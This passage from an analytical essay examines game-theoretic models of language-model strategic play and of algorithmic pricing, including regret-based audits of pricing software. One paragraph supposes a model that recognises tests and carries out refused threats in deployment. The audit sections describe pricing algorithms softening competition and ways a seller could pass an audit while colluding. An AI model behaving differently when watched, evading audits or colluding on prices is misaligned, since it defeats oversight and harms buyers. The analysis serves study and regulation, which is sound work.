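*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fitted level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to six language models of the GPT-4o generation. Pairs of models played 15 small games for 30 rounds each, which produced 14,400 choices. The average level in the fitted level-k models was between 0.7 and 1.1. It rose to between 1.0 and 1.5 when the prompt included a full record of earlier rounds. It fell for five of the six language models when they first discussed the game with an advisor, which was another model of the same type. Allowing for levels above 3 hardly improved the fit.

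The level-k version in *CHBench* can easily fit behaviour in a game with two actions, because it has a weight and an error rate for each level, while a player's overall behaviour is a single frequency. Einsiedler's measures are meant to reveal this flexibility.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models in 13 games, 30 times each. They combined a cognitive hierarchy with quantal response, so that players at higher levels also choose with less random error. The estimated levels varied widely between games. OpenAI's o1 had an average level of 4.7 in one competitive game but 0.1 in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1 had 0.1 and 2.7 in the same two games. For both models, the level estimated in one game would therefore have been a poor forecast of the level in the other.

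Some of this variation may come from the games, because players at different levels often choose the same action. In the prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 defects. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore uses four games designed so that each level up to at least 9 has its own action. In one, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the other's gets 24 more, and one whose number is 1 below gets 8 more. A level 0 player names 70, level 1 names 68, level 2 names 66, and so on down to level 10, which names 50.

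In one experiment, four models were told in words how deeply the opponent reasoned and were scored on whether they chose the exact best response. Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro did so in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game, at depths of up to ten steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54 percent. Its individual steps were correct, but it usually stopped one step short.

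Newer models can thus calculate at higher levels than those found in older models. A forecaster also needs to know which level a model adopts when nobody tells it how the opponent reasons. Zhang and Sarkar report that *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) placed models tuned for reasoning near level 3 in guessing games where people average less than 2. Teo cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which frontier models guessed about 18 in beauty contests. Against people who average 37, the winning guess would be about 25, so the models' guesses suited opponents who reason more deeply than people do.

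### Solving a game or remembering it

The prisoner's dilemma appears many times in language models' training data, so they may give the equilibrium answer without working it out. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It answered correctly on well-known games. They then gave it unnamed zero-sum games with random payoffs and asked for both players' equilibrium strategies. An answer counted as a success if the two players' possible gains from deviating totalled less than a fifth of the payoff range.

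When the best of four attempts was counted, the model succeeded in 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. Always choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome succeeded in 72, 74 and 28 percent of games, respectively. Showing the model three solved examples lowered its success rate in the two-action games from 34 to 10 percent.

The right training made a large difference. After Nie and colleagues trained the model on solved games with two or three actions, it succeeded in 61 percent of five-action games. They also built twelve-action games that reduce to three actions when dominated strategies are repeatedly eliminated. The trained model solved about 95 percent of these, but only 7 percent of ordinary twelve-action games. This is consistent with a model that discards dominated actions but can't find an equilibrium when many actions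 remain.

The experiment covers only zero-sum games, and its strict answer format can make a model look worse than it is. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a valid answer only 8 percent of the time. But Zhang and Sarkar cite Georgousis and colleagues, who changed the payoffs of familiar games and found that models kept playing the familiar strategy after the equilibrium had changed. A correct answer in a textbook game is therefore weak evidence for using Nash equilibrium to predict play in an unfamiliar one.

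### Backward induction

The centipede game tests subgame perfection directly. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-turn version in which the pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. The player to move can either pass or take three-quarters of the pot, which ends the game and leaves the rest to the other player.

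| Pot taken at turn | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (A moves) | 30 | 10 |
| 2 (B moves) | 20 | 60 |
| 3 (A moves) | 90 | 30 |
| 4 (B moves) | 40 | 120 |
| 5 (A moves) | 150 | 50 |
| 6 (B moves) | 60 | 180 |

If nobody takes the pot, the players get nothing in one version and split it equally in the other. In both versions, Player B does better by taking the pot on the last turn, so under backward induction Player A takes it on the first turn.

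Saponara and colleagues asked eight models for a choice at every turn, including turns that the model's own strategy would never reach. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B took the pot with near certainty at most turns, as subgame perfection predicts. GPT-5.1 passed at every turn of the version with an equal split. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the pot with certainty from the third turn on.

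Level-k reasoning can explain a strategy like GPT-5.4's. Suppose a level-1 player expects its opponent to take half the time. At turn 3, a level-1 Player A can take 90. If it passes, it gets 40 if Player B takes at turn 4, or 150 if Player B passes and it takes at turn 5. The average is 95, so it passes. At turn 4, a level-1 Player B can take 120 or pass for an average of 115, so it takes. A level-2 Player A expects this and takes at turn 3. The same reasoning at every turn has a level-2 player pass at the first two turns and take at the rest. The level assigned to a strategy again depends on what level 0 is assumed to do. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) assumes that level 0 stops where its own payoff is highest, and needs five steps to reach full backward induction in a six-turn game.

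No belief about the opponent could justify GPT-5.1's pass at the last turn, because no move follows it. Quantal response can't explain the pass either, because at any positive precision a player chooses the action with the higher payoff more than half the time. The model must have either acted on something other than its own payoff or misread the game.

Taking the pot at once is also weak evidence of backward induction. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B took it at most turns, but each scored below 23 percent on a test of whether players understood the rules. A model biased toward the word for "take" would produce the same data.

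#### The last round of a repeated game

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player earned nothing. Backward induction predicts defection in every round, but people typically cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of final rounds.

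| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99–100% | 56–57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3% | below 3% |

Only GPT-5 Nano came close to the subgame perfect path. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54 percent through round 9. Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's play to an equilibrium in which players build a reputation and then exploit it. A simpler explanation, which needs only one step of reasoning, is that the model is responding to an opponent it expects to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The best response to that strategy is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth.

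The Claude models cooperated in the final round more often than quantal response can predict, since defection always has the higher payoff there. The models may have treated that round like any other. Across all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. If 60 percent of its opponents cooperated in round 9, at these rates it would cooperate about 57 percent of the time in round 10.

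These figures are less precise than the size of the dataset suggests. The frontier models played each opponent only once per game, and every opponent was a fixed strategy, such as tit-for-tat or constant defection. The reported counts are also inconsistent, with 54,560 trials for one of the two designs but only 51,906 for the whole study.

Teo found no such drop in contributions in the last round among older models. In a ten-round public goods game, four players each decide how many of 20 tokens to contribute, and every token contributed returns 0.4 to each player. Contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy. People start by contributing about half their tokens and give less over time. Teo ran Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes under 360 combinations of settings, and their contributions mostly stayed level or rose. Even when the prompt identified the last round, the largest model kept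 contributing at four of five temperatures.

Teo concludes that these models recall a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game. "Level" is a loose term here, because a player reasoning at any level above 0 would contribute nothing. The finding also comes from a working draft about one model family, and Gemini 3's behaviour shows that it does not hold for all newer models.

#### Offers and rejections

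In the ultimatum game, Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered the other player 40 to 50 percent of the money, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. People offer about 40 percent on average. Subgame perfection does not predict such offers, but they can still be best responses to a belief about rejections. If the responder accepts, a proposer with 10 units keeps 6 by offering 4 and 9 by offering 1. If 4 is sure to be accepted, offering it is better when the chance that the responder accepts 1 is below two-thirds. An experimenter can test such a belief only by showing the responding model a low offer.

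### Versions, prompts and reasoning

Stronger models do not move steadily towards any one solution concept. In Affonso's cooperation games, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 percent with Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent with Gemini 3. Models varied much less in competitive games and came close to the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies. Forecasters therefore need to specify the model version when a game rewards cooperation, since a forecast based on the previous version could be too high or too low.

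Prompts can affect behaviour as much as model versions do. The pricing agents of Fish and colleagues charged different prices after small changes in wording. But in the centipede game, behaviour changed little when Saponara and colleagues asked the models to predict a human participant instead of acting as one. It changed more when they gave the models profiles of how much real participants cared about others' payoffs. Models with more generous profiles passed more often, and the average distance from human play fell by 25 percent in the version of the game that ended with nothing and by 36 percent in the version that ended with an equal split. Even with the profiles, a player who tossed a coin at each turn matched people better than six of the eight models did in the first version.

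A model's payoffs thus depend partly on its prompt. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) includes this in its solution concept by treating the prompt as the strategy. In a reasoning equilibrium, no user could do better by changing their prompt, given the other user's prompt and the fixed models. The resulting actions need not be an equilibrium of the original game, because there may be no prompt that makes a model play the best response.

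Suppose that every threatening prompt available to Threatener's user makes the model carry out refused threats at least 60 percent of the time. Target then loses at least 6 on average by refusing and 5 by giving in, so Target's user does best with a prompt that makes Target give in. A forecaster who applied subgame perfection to the actions would have predicted no threat. To use Zhu's concept, a forecaster has to measure how the model responds to each prompt and assume that users choose their prompts well.

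The effect of extended reasoning is less clear. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that most studies of strategic behaviour have used models without added reasoning or tools, and Saponara and colleagues switched reasoning off. Jia and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step had mixed effects. It raised Claude 3 Opus's estimated level from 1.1 to 4.3 in a competitive game and lowered it from 3.4 to 0.3 in a cooperative one. Affonso's data include two models with and without extended reasoning, and cooperation differed by only 0.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results don't establish what a current reasoning model would do in a centipede game when it has time to work through the game tree.

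### Invented histories

An experimenter can study off-path behaviour by writing a record of play that never happened and asking the model for its next move. In the threat game, the record would state that the model made a threat and Target refused it. Repeating the question many times gives an estimate of *q*, the probability that the model carries out a refused threat, even if its threats always succeed in ordinary play. When a model's parameters are fixed and it has no other memory, its choice depends only on the text it receives, so an invented record has the same effect as a real one with identical wording.

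In what economists call the strategy method, people are asked for a choice at every point in a game. Saponara and colleagues used a form of this method when they asked about all six turns. People may choose differently when they actually reach a given point, a concern that motivated *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025).

Invented histories can also show how a model forms beliefs. In a second experiment, Zhang and Sarkar replaced the description of the opponent with 30 of its past moves, which the models could look up. The researchers had generated these moves by quantal response around a chosen level. When the opponents were fairly precise, the models still chose the expected action in 81 to 91 percent of trials in the game with numbers from 50 to 70, but in only 10 to 18 percent of trials in an auction and under 3 percent in a bargaining game.

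The scoring probably exaggerates the failure in the bargaining game. Each player demands between 1 and 20 units. If the demands total 20 or less, both players get what they demanded. If the total is higher, the player with the lower demand gets 80 percent of it and the other gets nothing. By Zhang and Sarkar's formula, a level-1 opponent's most common demand is 19, but it makes that demand only about 41 percent of the time and often asks for less. Against this opponent, demanding 18, which they count as correct, earns about 5.9 on average, while demanding 15 earns about 10.5, so a model that responded well to the history would have received no credit.

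An experimenter can use a scripted opponent that actually deviates instead of inventing a history. This matters most when models cooperate so reliably that the experimenter never sees them punish, as in Kang's experiments. Affonso ran matches against scripted opponents as well as matches between models. Across the cooperation games in both kinds of match, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in only 0.3 percent of rounds that followed a defection by its opponent. Affonso likens this to a grim trigger, but tit-for-tat would also defect in the next round. To distinguish the two strategies, the experimenter has to make the opponent defect once and then return to cooperation, and see whether the model does the same.

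#### When a model recognises the situation

An invented history may contain moves the model would never have made. For example, a model that always takes the pot at turn 1 has to choose a move at turn 5 as though it had passed twice. It may imitate the player in the record, in which case its choice reveals little about its own strategy. The record also usually leaves out the reasoning the model would have written on earlier turns. Replacing one of the opponent's moves in a live game avoids both problems, but only reaches situations close to the model's usual path.

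In familiar games, a model may repeat an answer from its training data. A model trained on reports of ultimatum experiments may reject a low offer because people in those experiments did, but it might accept a similarly poor offer in a contract negotiation. Experimenters can check for this by putting the same payoffs into a different story or by changing the payoffs so that the textbook answer is no longer a best response.

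The model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently from how it would in deployment. In one of their prompts, Saponara and colleagues told the model that it was taking part in a behavioural experiment. Suppose a model drops refused threats in 95 percent of trials. If it recognises nine trials in ten as tests and always drops the threat in those, it must carry out half of its refused threats in the rest. Target would then do about equally well by refusing a real threat or giving in to it, although the overall result suggests that it can safely refuse.

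## What records of deployed systems can show

Observers of deployed agents can rarely run the experiments described so far. A competition authority cannot usually freeze a firm's pricing algorithm, force a rival to cut its price and record the response. It has only a record of actions and outcomes along the path of play, and many different strategies produce the same path. The record often omits payoffs too, because firms keep their costs private.

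Economists call this an identification problem, because even unlimited data of this kind would not settle which explanation is right. They usually choose an explanation by assuming a solution concept, so the answer depends on the concept they assume. Suppose two sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues both charge 1.78, and the analyst doesn't know that each unit costs 1 to make. If the analyst assumes that each price is a best response within the period, the demand formula implies a cost of about 1.35, and the record looks like ordinary competition between two inefficient firms. If the analyst assumes that the threat of retaliation keeps each seller from undercutting the other, the same record fits a cost of 1 and a large markup.

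### What an assumption of equilibrium adds

Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2008), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games*, removed the assumption of Nash equilibrium to measure how much it contributes to estimation. In their first example, two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns 0. Firm *i* earns *t*ᵢ if it enters alone and *t*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ if both enter. The firms know these payoffs, but the observer sees only which firms entered in each of many markets, and wants to estimate the losses from competition, *d*₁ and *d*₂.

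A rational firm enters if it would profit even against a rival (*t*ᵢ above *d*ᵢ) and stays out if it would lose money even alone (*t*ᵢ below 0). Between these thresholds, either choice is a best response to some belief about its rival. If only one firm is in this range, a second round of reasoning settles its choice, because its rival's choice is already certain. If both are, further rounds rule out none of the four outcomes, whereas pure-strategy Nash equilibrium allows only the two in which exactly one firm enters.

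Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer simulated this game with both losses equal to 0.5 and each *t*ᵢ drawn from a standard normal distribution. In markets with two equilibria, only Firm 2 entered. If the draws are independent, neither firm enters in 25.0 percent of markets, only Firm 1 enters in 30.9 percent, only Firm 2 in 34.6 percent, and both in 9.5 percent.

An observer who assumes pure-strategy Nash equilibrium can calculate from these shares that Firm 1's loss is between 0.50 and 0.68 and Firm 2's is between 0.30 and 0.50. An observer who assumes only that the firms are rational gets the same lower limits but no upper limits, so a loss of 10 for each firm would fit the shares equally well. Further rounds rule out some combinations of losses but do not give either loss an upper limit.

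Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer note that two rounds of rationality permit the same outcomes as Nash equilibrium with mixed strategies. However, a mixed equilibrium also determines how often each outcome occurs. Firms playing one would sometimes both stay out of a market where either could have profited alone. In the simulated record, the empty markets are exactly the 25 percent in which both firms would have lost money. The firms are therefore not mixing, and the narrow estimates still hold under Nash equilibrium.

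A few rounds can do almost as well as equilibrium in other games. In the second example, each firm knows only its own *t*ᵢ, so it acts on a belief about how likely its rival is to enter. With the same numbers as before, these beliefs can lie in the following ranges:

| Rounds of rationality assumed | Lowest belief that the rival enters | Highest belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
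| 3 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.413 | 0.420 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.417 | 0.417 |

If the game had several equilibria, the range would stop shrinking once it reached the lowest and highest of them.

In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, rationalizability never narrows a bidder's possible values to the single value that equilibrium implies. Suppose two bidders have values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium each bids half its value, so a bid of 0.40 reveals a value of 0.80. Two rounds of rationality imply only that the value is at least 0.45. More rounds raise this lower limit slightly, but no number of rounds rules out bids below the equilibrium amount.

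Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer describe a trade-off between robustness and predictive power that depends on the application, and they do not recommend giving up equilibrium. Aguirregabiria, in *Comment*, considers the question in a two-period game of entry and exit, where the observer also wants to learn how heavily firms discount the future. Knowing this helps the observer judge whether threats of punishment, which deter only patient firms, could explain the firms' behaviour.

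### Estimating values from low regret

Advertisers on a search engine bid for places beside the results and pay when someone clicks. The platform's records show their bids but not what a click is worth to them. Earlier studies inferred this value by assuming Nash equilibrium. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) instead assumes that advertisers have low external regret, meaning that no fixed bid would have earned them much more against the same bids by others. This assumption allows bids to keep changing and does not require advertisers to have correct beliefs about their rivals.

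The platform knows the auction rules and everyone's bids, so an analyst can calculate how many clicks any other fixed bid would have brought and what they would have cost. Let Δ*P* be the extra clicks and Δ*C* the extra cost. If a click is worth *v*, the advertiser's regret is at most ε when, for every alternative bid,

*v*Δ*P* ≤ Δ*C* + ε

Auction data can contradict the assumption that an advertiser has no regret, even though nobody observes how much the advertiser values a click. Suppose a higher bid would have brought 20 more clicks for another $24, and a lower bid would have lost 20 clicks and saved $16. An advertiser with no regret must then value a click at between $0.80 and $1.20. If the higher bid would have cost only another $12, the value would have to be at most $0.60 and at least $0.80, which is impossible. The advertiser must then have had some regret, and the smallest amount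 that fits the data is $2, at a value of $0.70 per click.

Nekipelov and colleagues show that their estimates, which do not assume equilibrium, become precise almost as quickly with more data as estimates that do. They applied the method to one week of data from nine advertising accounts in the same industry on Microsoft's Bing. The accounts changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, which suggested that algorithms were doing the bidding. For each of the many listings in an account, the researchers chose the value that made regret smallest relative to the earnings from the best fixed bid.

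About 30 percent of listings could be fitted with almost no regret. For the rest, regret was spread roughly evenly between zero and a shortfall of 40 percent. Average bids were about 60 percent of the inferred values. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret the higher regret as a sign that those bidders were still learning.

This modestly supports low regret as a forecast. The researchers chose the most favourable value per click for each listing, and most listings still showed regret. They also assumed that this value stayed the same all week, so a change in it could look like a failure to learn.

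Nobody could check the inferred values at Bing against the true ones. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tested the method in an experiment with 120 bidders. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) describes the findings as mixed, with less success for bidders who had low values.

The method calculates regret with rivals' bids held fixed, so it also can't show how rivals would have responded to a different bid. This is a serious limitation when two sellers watch each other's prices, though it may matter little in a large auction.

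### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied such sellers in the German retail petrol market, where algorithmic pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it or when, so they inferred adoption from structural breaks (abrupt, lasting changes) in markers of algorithmic pricing at each station. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available.

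Comparing adopters with other stations could confuse cause and effect, because a station might adopt the software when its margins are already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A headquarters decision affects many stations at once, so it is less likely to reflect conditions at any one of them.

Adoption raised margins only at stations that faced local competition. In markets with two stations, a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues found that market-level margins rose 28 percent when both stations adopted and did not change when only one did.

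This pattern makes it unlikely that the software raised margins just by estimating demand better, because stations without competitors should then have benefited too. The results instead suggest that the software weakened competition, although *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article based on the same research, says only that it "may have softened competition".

But the data do not show that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts. Two algorithms might also keep prices high because neither has learned that undercutting pays, as happened with many of the simulated Q-learners. Or, as Clark and Ershov mention, the software could serve as a hub for collusion among the firms that adopt it. Each explanation could produce higher margins when both stations adopt the software and no change when only one does. The explanations differ in what would happen if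 one station cut its price and kept responding as profitably as possible, but average margins do not show this. The data are therefore consistent with both Nash equilibrium and self-confirming equilibrium.

### Auditing prices for regret

A regulator may not need to know why prices are high. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes requiring every seller that uses a pricing algorithm to show that it has low calibrated regret, also called swap regret. A seller passes if no rule for replacing its prices with others would have raised its profit much.

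Regulators could instead run the algorithms on test inputs. Hartline and colleagues object that testers could try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and that a seller could hide collusion from them, as Volkswagen hid its cars' true emissions.

They use calibrated regret because sellers can charge high prices and still have zero external regret. In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer, while the best single price would have earned 0.177, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned 0.191 if it had replaced its 0.66 price with 0.60, and calibrated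 regret counts this missed profit.

#### Estimating sales at other prices

The regulator does not observe what a seller would have sold at a different price. Hartline and colleagues therefore require the algorithm to choose prices at random from a known distribution and to log that distribution, the price and the resulting sales. If the algorithm charges a certain price 10 percent of the time, each sale at that price counts ten times. Over 1,000 periods with one buyer each, 40 sales at that price would count as 400, so the estimated sales rate at that price would be 40 percent.

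In the original version, the seller must charge every possible price with some minimum probability. If there are 10 prices and the minimum is 1 percent, the seller chooses at random in up to a tenth of periods.

The audit also needs a lot of data. With these 10 prices, the formula requires about 6.8 billion periods to estimate regret to within 5 percent of the highest price with 95 percent confidence. This figure comes from a worst-case guarantee, so fewer periods may be enough in practice, but *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges that the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

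The refined audit also allows sellers to avoid some prices, in which case it assumes the highest regret that fits the data. If a seller charges $5 and $8 but never $7, and 60 percent of buyers pay $5, the audit must allow that 60 percent might also have paid $7. A seller that never tries other prices will therefore find it hard to pass, even if its price is the best one.

#### High prices that pass

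A seller with low regret can still charge high prices, so the regulator needs to audit both sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* showed that a rival can steer a learning seller towards high prices, and according to the refined paper this can happen even when the learning seller has vanishing calibrated regret. The rival, however, would fail the audit. In the earlier example with a $10 buyer, the rival, Seller B, earned about $2.45 per period but could have earned $9.98 by always undercutting Seller A's $9.99, so its regret was more than $7 per period.

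A seller can also pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. The regulator knows only a range of possible costs, and the audit uses the cost in that range that makes the seller's regret smallest. The sellers charging 1.78 would have no regret if the range included a cost of 1.35. The refined paper found the same problem in simulations of Q-learning sellers, whose estimated regret was high when the cost range was narrow but low when it extended far above the true cost. It proposes that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in that market.

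A forecaster could explain a failed audit in several ways. The audit measures regret with rivals' prices held fixed, so regret is high both for a seller that keeps its price high because it correctly expects retaliation and for one that has never learned to undercut. Hartline and colleagues accept that the first seller fails because they count equilibria that rely on punishment as collusive, and they argue that sellers have no good reason to use algorithms that optimise badly.

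Passing the audit also does not predict what the algorithm will do next. In an example from the refined paper, a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm. If the competitive one runs, the seller passes, because the audit is based on the record, not the program that produced it.

### Events that disturb the usual path

Variation in outside conditions can sometimes take the place of an experiment. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer give conditions under which assuming two rounds of rationality is enough to recover the losses from competition exactly. The main requirement is that outside conditions make a firm's rival almost certain to enter some markets and almost certain to stay out of others. An analyst can then infer from the firm's choices what it earns with and without competition, whatever the firm believes about its rival in other markets.

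An outage comes closest to a forced deviation. If one seller's software fails and leaves its price too low for a day, the seller did not choose the cut, so its timing is unlikely to depend on what the rival was about to do. An observer can therefore study how the rival responds.

The size of the rival's first price cut is weak evidence of punishment. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a seller that cared only about its profit in the next period would respond to a price of 1.62 by charging about 1.54, and the trained rivals made cuts of about the same size. Whether the rival keeps its price low after the first seller has repaired the fault is more informative. A fault that leaves the price too high is also a useful comparison, because the Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited cut their prices after increases as well.

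Cost shocks are harder to interpret because they change payoffs. If a supplier charges one seller more, that seller's new price reflects its changed payoffs, although its rival's reply may still be informative. When a shock affects all sellers, it is hard to separate each seller's reaction to its own costs from its reaction to the others' prices. Temporary fuel-tax cuts are one such shock. Drolsbach, Gail and Klotz (2022), in *Pass-through of Temporary Fuel Tax Reductions*, studied how much of these cuts in Europe reached buyers.

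A new firm's entry into a market can show whether the incumbent will start a price war. But entrants tend to avoid incumbents they expect to fight, so the incumbents that face entry are not a fair sample. The same problem arises with refusals in the threat game. Suppose that half of 100 Threateners would carry out a refused threat, and that Targets refuse 10 percent of those Threateners but 80 percent of the others. The record would contain 45 refused threats, of which Threateners carried out only 5, or 11 percent. An observer who took 11 percent as the rate for all Threateners would badly underestimate the danger of refusing.

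Agents that are still learning may also change their strategies in response to the event. If Target refused by accident and Threatener dropped the threat, both Target and an observer would learn that Target's belief was false.
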